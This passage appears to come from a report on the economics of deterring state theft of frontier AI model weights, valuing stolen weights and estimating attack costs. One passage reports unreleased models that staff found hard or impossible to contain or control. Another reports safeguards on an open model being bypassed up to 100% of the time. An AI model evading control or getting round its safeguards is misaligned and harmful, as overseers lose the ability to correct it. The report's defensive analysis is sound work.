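Moving first is also not always an advantage. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* summarises a 1993 result by Leininger that two rivals who can choose when to move as well as how much to spend will agree that the one with less to gain should go first. In the first row of the table, the state has less to gain, and the developer's total cost would be 36 instead of 40 if it could see the state's spending before choosing its own. But the developer can't wait, because the state prepares in secret and the theft takes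 place before the developer can respond. It can only move first, by building a defence the state can observe, or move simultaneously, by building one the state can't.

### Whether people are deterred as the theory predicts

Laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt that a strong first move makes a rival give up. Brookins and colleagues paid 176 students to play 30 rounds of a contest in which the second player saw the first player's investment. In one treatment the prize was worth 500 points to both players, and theory predicted that each would invest 125. Even in the last 15 rounds, after players had learned to spend less, first movers invested 251 on average and second movers 208. First movers seemed to follow a rule of investing half of the prize's value to them. Second movers tended either to drop out or to match the first mover's investment or slightly exceed it.

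An experiment by Weimann, Yang and Vogt in 2000 is closer to the problem of deterrence. Brookins and colleagues report that theory predicted a first bid large enough to keep the second player out. First movers in fact bid either very aggressively or very tamely. Some second movers bid nothing, as predicted, but others bid so much that they could expect to lose money. Nelson and Ryvkin (2025), in *Contests with sequential moves*, also did not find the large pre-emptive investments that theory predicts, and later movers in their contests responded aggressively to what others had spent.

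An intelligence agency has more time, more analysts and much more at stake than a student in a 75-minute session, so it may calculate better. But it may also dislike being shut out, and its officials may not bear the cost of a wasted operation. A rival that overspends for these reasons behaves as if its G were higher than it is, so a defence set exactly at the threshold may fail.

### The firm's loss and everyone's loss

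The developer in the bottom row of the table loses 100 from a theft that is worth 400 to the state. Suppose the same theft would cost society 1,000, including the developer's loss. The price of deterrence is still 400, since it depends on the state's gain and not on who suffers the loss. Deterrence is now worth buying because the loss is more than twice that price.

Left to itself, the firm spends 6.25, and the expected cost to society is about 881. Deterrence would lower society's cost to 400 but raise the firm's own expected cost from 94 to 400, so the firm will not choose it voluntarily. A government that wanted the firm to pay for deterrence would have to give it at least 306 in support or require the spending by law. If the social loss were only 600, full deterrence would not be justified, but the best budget for society would still be 225, which would reduce the chance of theft from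 87.5% to 25%.

The state also has to see the defences. If it can't, both sides choose at the same time. When a theft would cause a loss of 1,000, society's best choice is then to spend 204 and accept a 29% chance of theft, which raises its total expected cost from 400 to 490. But a defence is harder to defeat when its details are secret, so a developer would ideally let a state know how strong its defences are without revealing how they work.

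A firm that counts only its own losses may spend too little or too much on security. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) notes that a 2015 extension of Gordon and Loeb's model found underinvestment, because firms ignored the harm that a breach does to others. Bono argues that when attackers choose among firms, each firm's defence also pushes attackers towards the rest. The firm counts this as a benefit although society gains nothing from it, so firms may spend too much on their own protection. He argues that they also spend too little on sharing warnings about attacks, because most of the benefit goes to others. This is an economic argument that Bono does not prove for a game with many defenders.

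Redirection matters for frontier weights if two companies hold models of about the same quality, because a state that gives up on one company can steal from the other and cause much the same social loss. In the example, fully deterring theft from both would cost 800, which is worth spending only if the social loss is at least 1,600. If the loss is 1,000, society does better to spend about 156 on each company and accept a 37.5% chance of theft. Strong security at one company is therefore worth much less to society while a comparable model is less well protected elsewhere.

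### Discovery, repair and copied weights

The race that Majumdar and Chavan analyse, in which both sides look for the same flaw, leads to the same contest function. If the defender finds flaws at rate m, and each unit of the attacker's effort finds them at rate r, the attacker wins with chance ry/(ry + m), which is the formula above with m/r in place of θz. With a repair rate of μ, an intrusion lasts 1/μ days on average. If the attacker gains g for each day inside the system, it stays out when

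m × μ ≥ g × r / c

In Majumdar and Chavan's notation, this condition is mμ ≥ vr/c_A. Only the product of m and μ matters, so doubling the speed of repair deters the attacker as much as doubling the speed of discovery.

If the repair rate is fixed, an intrusion is worth g/μ to the attacker, which corresponds to G. The discovery rate needed for deterrence is then M = rG/c. Write κ for the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit, and L for the defender's expected loss from an intrusion. There are three regimes:

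- If κ × M is at most half of L, the defender should buy full deterrence.
- If discovery is more expensive than that, the defender should buy some of it and accept that attacks will continue.
- If discovery is more expensive still, the defender should rely on what it already has.

The factor of two from the leader–follower contest reappears for the same reason. The third regime exists because the defender starts with some capability. In the basic contest the developer starts with none, so the first dollar is always worth spending. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative example, the existing discovery rate is 1, the deterrent rate is 4 and the loss is 8. The defender buys full deterrence if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, and nothing if it costs 2 or more. At a cost of 1.5, it raises its discovery rate to about 1.8, and the chance of compromise falls from one half to one third.

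Deterrence costs less when the defender can buy both discovery and repair. In another example, it costs 3.40 through discovery alone and 2.58 with the best mix. Repair also helps when attacks are too cheap to deter. With an attack cost of 0.25 per unit of effort, a defender that can improve both capabilities has the same 58% chance of compromise as one that can improve only discovery, but its expected time under compromise is 0.25 instead of 0.58.

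For a developer protecting weights, those two outcomes are equally bad if the intruder can copy the file quickly. Majumdar and Chavan assume that gains and losses build up for as long as the intrusion lasts, which fits an attacker misusing a live AI system. A thief who copies weights collects the whole prize, G, when the copy is complete, whatever the repair rate. The developer therefore has to reach the deterrence threshold through discovery alone, although repair still closes the route to the next model.

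Response does matter while the copy is still on its way out. Suppose that copying takes T days, and that the developer expels intruders at rate μ. The chance that an intruder stays long enough to finish is e^(−μT), so the prize from winning the race shrinks by that factor, and so does the discovery rate needed for deterrence. The following figures are illustrative:

| Time needed to copy the weights | Average time to expel an intruder | Chance that the copy is completed | 
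|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 day | 96% |
| 10 days | 30 days | 72% |
| 10 days | 5 days | 14% |

Only the product μT matters, so slowing the copy tenfold is worth as much as responding ten times as fast. The size of the weights, which RAND expects to make theft easier to notice, is therefore also an economic advantage for the defender, because large weights take longer to copy. If an attacker can copy the weights out within an hour, even a team that expels intruders within a day, which is excellent by most standards, adds almost no protection.

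### When the attacker aims at the defences

So far θ has been a constant, so a unit of defence offsets the same amount of attack however the state spends its money. Bono argues that this is wrong because attackers adapt to the defences they find. They invest in avoiding detection if a company is good at detecting intrusions, and flood it with alerts if it is good at sorting through them.

In Bono's model, spending on attack capabilities strengthens the attack whatever the defender has done, and it also reduces the value of each unit of defence. The second effect is proportional to the amount of defence in place, so more defence can raise the attacker's return on investment.

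To illustrate with Bono's formula, suppose the chance of a breach is 50% with no defence and 25% with two units of defence. The attacker can buy a new capability that makes its attack 20% stronger and halves the effectiveness of any defence.

| Units of defence | Chance of a breach without the new capability | With it | Gain to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
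| 20 | 4.5% | 9.8% | 5.3 points |

If the capability costs 8% of the prize, the attacker should buy it against two units of defence but not against zero or 20. Although the moderate defence prompts the purchase, it is still better than no defence because it lowers the chance of a breach from 50% to 37.5%. That reduction is only half of what the developer would have expected if θ were fixed.

In Bono's game, the two sides adjust their spending to each other, with neither moving first, until neither wants to change. He distinguishes three cases by how quickly attack spending erodes the defence. When erosion is slow, the attacker's best investment falls to zero once defence reaches a moderate level, and the outcome favours the defender. At an intermediate speed, both sides invest, and as defences improve, the attacker's best investment rises and then falls, as in Ebel and Mitra's model. When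 erosion is fast, the attacker keeps investing heavily against any defence the developer would choose to buy, and both sides settle into high spending.

Nobody has measured how quickly a frontier developer's defences erode, so it isn't known which case applies. The speed probably differs from one defence to another. An attacker can learn what a detection tool recognises and avoid it, but can't regain by study the opportunities lost when fewer machines hold the weights. A developer that fears fast erosion therefore has reason to prefer measures that remove opportunities, even if they cost more per unit of protection at first.

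Two of Bono's points are especially relevant to model weights. He finds that a defender who invests late reaches the same final balance as one who invests early, but suffers more breaches on the way. A developer that loses its weights in one of those breaches does not recover them by reaching that balance. In an extension with several routes of attack, he also notes that a state seeking a very large prize will switch to simpler tactics that are less likely to expose it, rather than give up, when a defence makes its preferred tactics unprofitable.

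### Repeated takeovers

The contests above end when the state either gets the weights or gives up. But intruders also fight long campaigns for control of a network, repeatedly gaining and losing access. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game over a single resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can seize the resource at any moment for a fixed cost, but neither can see who holds it without making a move. Each player tries to maximize the share of time it holds the resource, minus the cost of its moves.

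Suppose both players move at regular intervals with a random starting point, and measure costs in days of control. As an illustration, let a takeover cost the attacker c = 4 days and a reset cost the defender d = 1 day. In equilibrium, the defender resets the system every 2c = 8 days and the attacker seizes it about once every 32 days. The attacker holds the system one eighth of the time, but its moves cost the same amount, so its net gain is zero. The defender holds it the other seven eighths of the time and spends the equivalent of one eighth on resets, for a net benefit of 75%.

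The defender can do better by committing to resets slightly more often than every eight days. A takeover then gives the attacker less than four days of control on average, which is worth less than the takeover costs, so the attacker's best choice is to drop out. The defender keeps control the whole time, and its net benefit rises to almost 87.5%. Spending more on resets to deter the attacker is worthwhile here because a reset costs so much less than a takeover. If resets cost more than takeovers, the defender's net benefit in equilibrium is zero. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap, for instance by running services on virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy. They also find that regular resets work badly against an attacker that learns when the last one took place, because it can take over right afterwards, an advantage that random intervals remove.

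The model of a whole campaign is limited to attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Copying a finished AI model is a one-time mission. The game does fit the passwords and machines a thief must control to reach the weights. It also fits a state that wants every new AI model as the developer trains it, because the state loses future models each time it loses access. Frequent resets can also interrupt a slow copy, although a thief who keeps the part already copied can resume after getting back in.

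## What stolen weights are worth to a state

The deterrence threshold in both main models above depends partly on G, a state's willingness to pay for a frontier model's weights. In the contest model, the price of deterrence rises in proportion to G. Governments don't announce what they would pay, so a developer has to estimate G from what a state could do with the weights and how well it could manage without them.

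### The parts of the prize

A state gains most directly by using the model, and cyber operations are the clearest example. In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A state that held the weights in those months could have looked for the same flaws to exploit them. The opportunity would have been short, because by September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities whose weights anyone can download.

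Military planning, intelligence analysis and industrial research might be worth more in total, but the gains go to many users, who together need far more computing power.

All these gains are temporary, because the state would eventually reach the same level by some other route. The main benefit of theft is reaching it sooner, so a state that would otherwise have needed six more months can use the capability six months earlier.

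A government that sees AI as a race may also value reducing its rival's lead. The rival keeps its own copy, so it loses only exclusive access to the model. The six months the thief gains are the same six months of lead the rival loses, so an estimate should count them twice only if the state values its relative position in addition to what it can do with the model.

The weights can also help a state build its next model. Its engineers can train them further, use them to generate as much training data as they like, and have the model write code and run experiments. A developer can refuse to let customers use the model in these ways, but it has no control over a stolen copy.

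Resale adds little to the value of stolen weights for a state. The buyers who would pay most are other governments in the same race, and selling to them gives away the advantage that made the theft worthwhile. The first buyer could also copy the file and undercut the seller. If the state sold public access instead, it would have to use chips to serve customers and compete with free models, and the developer might recognise its own model.

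### The next-best route sets the ceiling

A state with other ways to get a similar model should pay only for what theft adds. Each alternative costs something and leaves the state some months behind where the stolen weights would have put it. So

G = the lowest total, among the alternatives, of (cost of the route + value of the months lost by taking it)

In the following illustration, each month is worth $1 billion to the state after allowing for a shortage of chips.

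| Alternative to theft | Cost | Months lost | Value of those months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an equally good model | $4 billion | 9 | $9 billion | $13 billion |
| Wait for open weights of the same quality | Nothing | 6 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Distil from public models | $0.5 billion | 4 | $4 billion | $4.5 billion |

A state that could only train or wait would pay up to $6 billion for the weights. If it could also distil, it would pay no more than $4.5 billion. The cost of training doesn't affect G here because the state has cheaper choices, so a developer can't estimate G from its own training bill. If developers stopped distillation, G would go back up to $6 billion, and the weights would need stronger protection.

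Chips limit what a state can do with any model, stolen or not. An intelligence agency can run a few copies on a modest number of chips, while supplying a whole economy takes large data centres. A state short of chips would presumably serve its most valuable uses first, so half the chips it wants could give it well over half the value. But a shortage also slows the state's own training, which makes its alternatives to theft worse and so raises G.

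### How close open weights come

A state can wait for an open model without paying anything, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is probably the most useful single number for estimating G. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score was 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Several flagship open models since 2024 were between two and six months behind when they were released.

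The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared slightly older open models with closed ones and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By these measures, stealing the weights of a publicly deployed model could save an intelligence service up to twice as much time as it would save a manufacturer.

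Published test scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A state that cares about real performance should give more weight to the private tests, which would mean a higher G.

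On the other hand, one of the usual reasons to steal weights is to get a model without working safeguards, and open weights already offer that. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation requires only the ability to query a model, not a break-in. In a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

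According to the agencies, the companies developed their models much faster and spent less on training as a result. They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released later, among the models it copied from.

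The agencies say the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered or paid for them. Awareness is still enough to affect G, because a government that knows its companies are catching up has less reason to pay for a theft.

China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

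Moonshot has said that its earlier Kimi K3 improved because of a new architecture and was not a distilled copy. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, but Moonshot could have collected data before then or found ways around the defences.

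Who is right makes little difference to today's G, because either way a state can have a model about three months behind the public frontier without stealing anything. The dispute matters more for the future. Better defences against distillation would widen the gap and make theft more valuable if Chinese companies caught up mainly through distillation, but would hardly change G if they caught up through their own research.

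### Models the public cannot use

All these gaps are measured from public models, and the developers have better ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

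Outsiders can't distil a model that only its developer's staff can use, and open weights that match today's public models would still be behind an unreleased one. If an unreleased model were three months ahead of the public frontier (an illustrative figure), stealing it would save a state about six months compared with using open weights, twice as much as stealing a public model. Mills reports that the companies are debating internally whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would end outside distillation of those models and raise G, although a company that doesn't serve the public can also keep fewer copies of the weights.

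The same sources say that in internal tests the unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. A thief would have the same problem and would know less about how the developer trained the model. A cautious government might therefore pay less for such a model than its abilities alone would justify.

### What espionage has been worth

Nobody has measured what a state gained from stolen model weights, but there is good evidence on stolen industrial technology. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West, with 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each tagged with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in a draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. They tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed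 more in industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information. They measured total factor productivity, which is roughly how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

The Stasi may have chosen industries that were about to catch up anyway, or ones that were falling behind, and either would distort the result. Glitz and Meyersson controlled for each industry's initial gap and for patenting, as a proxy for ordinary research. They also ran the analysis using only changes in information from informants already active in 1970, and again using only changes that occurred when productive informants stopped reporting. The estimated effect of espionage was larger in both cases, but not by a statistically significant amount. They found no similar effect overall in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information.

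Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their estimate in an earlier draft was less than half as large, so the result depends a good deal on the estimation method.

A small number of items produced most of the benefit. The Stasi gave its top grade to only 2.8% of the items it assessed, and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. The weights of a leading model would surely earn that top grade.

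Espionage also worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, probably because its engineers could use what they received. Weights are easier to use than technical documents because they are a finished product. A state still needs strong researchers to build on them, but East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the draft's simulation, this loss of domestic research cancelled roughly a quarter of the direct gain. A state that relies on stolen models could likewise become less able to build its own, which would reduce the long-run value of theft.

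There is less evidence on the value of any single technology. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a chip and manufacturing information in May and June 1988, and the chip technology in September. Glitz and Meyersson cite an estimate that the company received materials worth more than 8 million Deutsche Marks from the Stasi between 1977 and 1989. The chip accounts for only part of that sum, which measures the value of the materials rather than what the company gained from them.

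The chip technology arrived 21 months after the request. An operation that slow would take longer than any of the gaps between closed and open models, so a state can't choose today's best model and expect to get it while it is still ahead of open ones. It needs to keep its access until there is a good model to steal, and the months saved should be counted only from the day it can run its copy.

### An illustrative valuation

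The earlier table valued a month at $1 billion after allowing for chips. Suppose that this comes from a lead worth $2 billion a month, of which the state can capture half with the chips it has. If the next-best route is to wait six months for open weights, then

G = $2 billion × 6 × 0.5 = $6 billion

A figure of six months could apply to an unreleased model that is three months ahead of public ones, or to a public model that the state wants for cyber operations. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, then all three together. All figures are illustrative.

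| Input | Low value | G | High value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a month's lead | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Months saved | 3 | $3 billion | 12 | $12 billion |
| Share usable with available chips | 20% | $2.4 billion | 90% | $10.8 billion |
| All three | | $0.3 billion | | $54 billion |

The highest estimate is 180 times the lowest, and in the contest model the cost of deterrence would vary by the same factor. The table also values every month equally, but the advantage shrinks as newer models appear. If its value shrinks in proportion, halving the months saved cuts G to a quarter.

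A single event can also change more than one input. If a chip shortage lowered the usable share from 50% to 40% but slowed the state's alternatives enough that theft saved eight months instead of six, G would rise slightly, to $6.4 billion.

There is some public evidence on how many months a theft saves, but very little on what each month is worth. East Germany's espionage programme provides a rough check. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* converts the 2017 estimate into an annual income gain of 0.3%. In an illustrative $20 trillion economy, that would be $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month, for a programme that covered most of industry. For a single model, $2 billion a month is therefore high, unless the model is useful across much of the economy or has strategic uses that national income doesn't capture.

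Valuing each use separately can help. Suppose $0.8 billion of the $2 billion value of a month's lead comes from intelligence work, where theft saves six months and the state has enough chips for 90% of the work it wants to do. The other $1.2 billion comes from industry, where theft saves three months and the state has enough chips for only 25%. Intelligence is then worth $4.3 billion and industry $0.9 billion, for a total of $5.2 billion. Intelligence makes up over 80% of G, although it accounts for only 40% of the value of a month's lead. If a state is short of chips, a developer should probably base its estimate on the few uses that need little computing power.

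### Why budgets and share prices mislead

A large government could afford even the $54 billion at the top of the range, but it wouldn't necessarily pay that much. If the weights are worth $6 billion to the state, it should refuse an operation that costs $7 billion, however rich it is, because it has better uses for the money. RAND's figure of up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation covers the resources available to such an operation, which also differ from G.

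What a state spends on a theft can understate what the theft is worth to it, since a state pays no more than it has to. In the late 1980s, East Germany's foreign intelligence service had an annual operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. The Stasi put the economic benefit of its industrial espionage at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year, nearly 50 times that budget if the two currencies are counted equally. Glitz and Meyersson estimated an even larger benefit but advise caution about such figures, and the operating budget may leave out costs such as salaries. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that East Germany would have paid far more if it had needed to. A developer that relied only on past spending would probably set G too low.

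The developer's market value is no better a guide. Investors pay for expected profits, which depend on customers, staff, data centres and future models, and a thief who copies one model gets none of these. If the weights save a state $6 billion worth of time, G is $6 billion whether investors value the developer at $100 billion or $1 trillion.

Evidence from other industries also shows that a victim's loss (L) can be very different from the thief's gain (G). Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, 80% of them for China's benefit. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, while there was no such fall at firms that spies targeted without success. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60% over a decade, yet Chinese exports had no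 net gain. The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, so a frontier AI company, which replaces its models every few months, might lose less. In these cases, L was large and the commercial part of G seems to have been small.

The weights of some models could be worth more to a state than the whole company that built them is worth to investors. For example, a small company with modest profits might build the best model for finding software flaws, which an intelligence service might value highly. Such a company would be an attractive target and would have little money to defend itself.

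## What an attack costs a state

In both main models, the deterrence threshold depends on the ratio G/c, where c is what the state pays for each unit of effort. Overestimating c tenfold therefore has the same effect on the threshold as underestimating G tenfold. A developer can easily overestimate c, because it could put the cost of the same operation at $502 million or $2 million depending on which expenses it counts.

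### Four kinds of cost

Before a state can attack, it has to build a capability. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) groups the requirements into people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, and Smeets thinks few observers appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. The state spends most of this money before it picks a target, and it can't get it back by leaving that target alone.

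Reusing the capability costs much less. The state pays for staff time, research on the new target and the machines its operators work from.

Each time a state exploits a flaw, it also risks losing the ability to use it again. A victim that discovers the operation can have the flaw fixed and warn other organisations, and the state may then be unable to exploit it anywhere.

Finally, a team that spends a year on one company can't work on another target that year, so the state gives up whatever its next-best operation would have produced. For a top-priority target this loss may be small, because a government can move staff from its least valuable work.

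The building cost is a one-off. The other three costs together make up the marginal attack cost. If one unit of effort is one attempt, this is the c that a state with an existing capability should use:

c = running cost + (chance of exposure × value of the capability lost) + net value of the best operation given up

Suppose an attempt costs $2 million to run, has a 20% chance of exposing tools worth $100 million, and occupies a team that could otherwise carry out an operation worth $8 million. Then c is $30 million, two thirds of which comes from the risk of exposure. A developer that is good at detecting intrusions raises c even when it detects them too late to prevent the theft, provided it shares what it learns so that others can fix the same flaw. Diplomatic and legal penalties would add to c in the same way.

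### Why "cost to break in" misleads

RAND argues that the cost of breaking into a system, which security specialists often use to judge it, is the wrong measure for states with large existing programmes. These states routinely develop and maintain attack capabilities and can use them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than buying or developing a capability from scratch. RAND's example of that full cost is an estimated $500,000 for an exploit that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser.

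If a capability costs $500 million to build and is used in 50 operations, the building cost averages $10 million per operation. A government can use that average to decide whether to build the capability, but once the capability exists, the average has no bearing on whether one more target is worth attacking.

The next table uses the illustrative G of $6 billion from the previous section and Ebel and Mitra's formula for the threshold, 1 − e^(−c/G).

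| What the developer counts as the cost of an attempt | c | Deterrence threshold (chance of success per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $2 million | 0.03% |
| Running cost plus a 1/50 share of the building cost | $12 million | 0.2% |
| Running cost, risk of exposure and the operation given up | $30 million | 0.5% |
| Running cost plus the whole building cost | $502 million | 8% |

The third row is correct for a state that already owns the capability. A developer that relied on the fourth row would stop improving its defences at a vulnerability of 8%, and the state would then have about a 94% chance of getting the weights. In the contest model, where the cost of deterrence is inversely proportional to c, the same developer would budget about a seventeenth of that cost.

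### Tools that work on only one target

A state can't always reuse a cyber weapon. Lin points out in *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons* that the cost of a cyber weapon is almost entirely research and development, and that a small change in the target's configuration can make the weapon useless. Two nearly identical targets may need different weapons, so a state can't spread the cost over as many targets as it could with a missile design. Lin adds that armed forces have to prepare access to many systems they will never attack, which raises the cost of each attack they carry out.

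Smeets's *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* describes a good deal of reuse in malware development. Researchers have linked Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, to an earlier worm called Fanny and to several espionage tools. Developers also learn from their mistakes. The Shamoon virus, which wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, contained at least four significant coding errors, and later Iranian malware seems more carefully designed.

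Lin writes mainly about weapons that must have a precise effect on a military target, whereas RAND writes about stealing a file. A thief can use the same flaw in a common product against many companies, so RAND's argument probably fits weight theft better as long as the developer runs much the same software as everyone else. A developer with unusual systems could force the state to spend the whole $500 million on something it can't use against any other target.

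How much this helps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If failure ruins the specially built tool, the state has to pay about $502 million for every attempt, and the threshold is 8%. If the state can reuse the tool for $2 million per attempt, it pays the $500 million only once. The threshold then rises from 0.03% to just 0.05%, because a $6 billion prize easily covers the tool and hundreds of attempts. Unusual systems are therefore worth far more to a developer that also detects failed attempts and changes its defences after each one. Schechter and Smith's point about competitors also implies a drawback of unusual systems, which is that the state loses little elsewhere if the victim discovers the tool.

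### The Defense Science Board's tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by advisers to the Pentagon, ranks attackers in six tiers by skill and resources.

| Tiers | What the attackers can do |
|---|---|
| I and II | Use flaws that are already public |
| III and IV | Discover new flaws and use them; Tier IV has larger, well-organised teams |
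| V and VI | Spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems, for instance by altering products before delivery; Tier VI adds spies and physical access, and runs many operations at once |

At the time, the board placed only a few countries in the top two tiers, including the United States, China and Russia. Its dollar figures are estimates of what an attacker must invest to build the capability to operate at a given tier, so they are not comparable with RAND's OC5 budget, which is for a single operation.

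The board also observed that top-tier attackers use the simplest methods that will work, which lets them hide among ordinary attacks and keep their best techniques secret. A state would behave like this if exposure were one of its largest costs. Basic security therefore has some value even against the most capable states. If a developer stops every simple method, the state must either give up or risk exposing a technique it would rather save, which raises c even if the technique would work.

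### What states spend

Public figures for cyber budgets come from leaks, official requests and second-hand estimates. *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (The Japan Times, 2013) describes American budget documents that The Washington Post obtained. The 2020 figures and those for North Korea and China are from RAND, and the fiscal 2026 request is from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*.

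| State | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2011 | 231 offensive cyber operations |
| United States | Leaked in 2013 | $652 million for GENIE, a project that plants hidden software in foreign networks |
| United States | 2020 | At least $3.7 billion for military cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training |
| United States | Fiscal 2026 (request) | $5.4 billion for military cyberspace operations |
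| North Korea | Cited in 2024 | An alleged $400 million to $800 million, or 10% to 20% of the military budget |
| China | Cited in 2024 | More than 175,000 hackers, as the FBI's director implied |

American spending has kept growing. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports a request of $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, apparently for fiscal 2027. These sums pay for defence and training as well as attacks, and the budget categories may differ from year to year.

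GENIE's $652 million and the 231 operations describe different activities, so dividing one by the other, which gives $2.8 million, does not show what an operation cost. RAND also notes that the American agencies planned to place millions of implants. The 2026 request allows a slightly better check. It includes $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force, the operational arm of US Cyber Command. Smeets, writing some years earlier, put the number of Cyber Command teams at 133. If that is still roughly right, a team costs about $10 million a year on average, which is also RAND's upper limit for an OC4 operation. However, many of the teams defend networks rather than attack them.

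A top-priority (OC5) operation costing $1 billion would use 19% of the American budget request for 2026. It would exceed North Korea's entire alleged cyber spending for a year, even at the top of the range. RAND's OC5 operations take years, so a state can spread the expense, but a small programme would still have to give up a much larger share of its other work than a large one. That can keep a poorer state from an attack that a richer one would make, even if both value the weights equally.

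### What a software flaw costs

Another common measure of attack costs is the price of software flaws. In 2013 the Defense Science Board reported that toolkits for using known flaws cost between $40 and $4,000. The $500,000 in RAND's 2024 example is for a flaw that the browser's maker does not know about and so cannot yet fix. RAND gives the figure as an example of the estimates people make, so it is a weak guide to market prices in late 2026, particularly now that AI finds flaws in large numbers.

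Even an accurate price for a software flaw would cover only one part of an attack. A browser flaw may get an intruder onto an employee's computer but nowhere near the weights. The price is more useful as an upper limit on what a state loses when a victim discovers the flaw. If the state can buy a replacement for $500,000, it loses no more than that, plus some delay. Discovery is a serious threat only when the state could lose something it can't quickly replace, such as an agent inside a company or access that took years to arrange.

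### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of states paying heavily to attack one well-protected target. The United States and Israel designed it to damage the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) used Stuxnet to test the common belief that attacking is cheaper than defending. She estimated what the operation cost each side and compared those costs with the value each side placed on the outcome. She judged that value partly by the revenue the United States and Iran had been willing to lose in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

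According to Slayton's summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defence. Both sides appear to have valued the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. Slayton describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates made after the event. Taken literally, they mean the attackers could have spent anywhere from about as much as Iran to 90 times as much.

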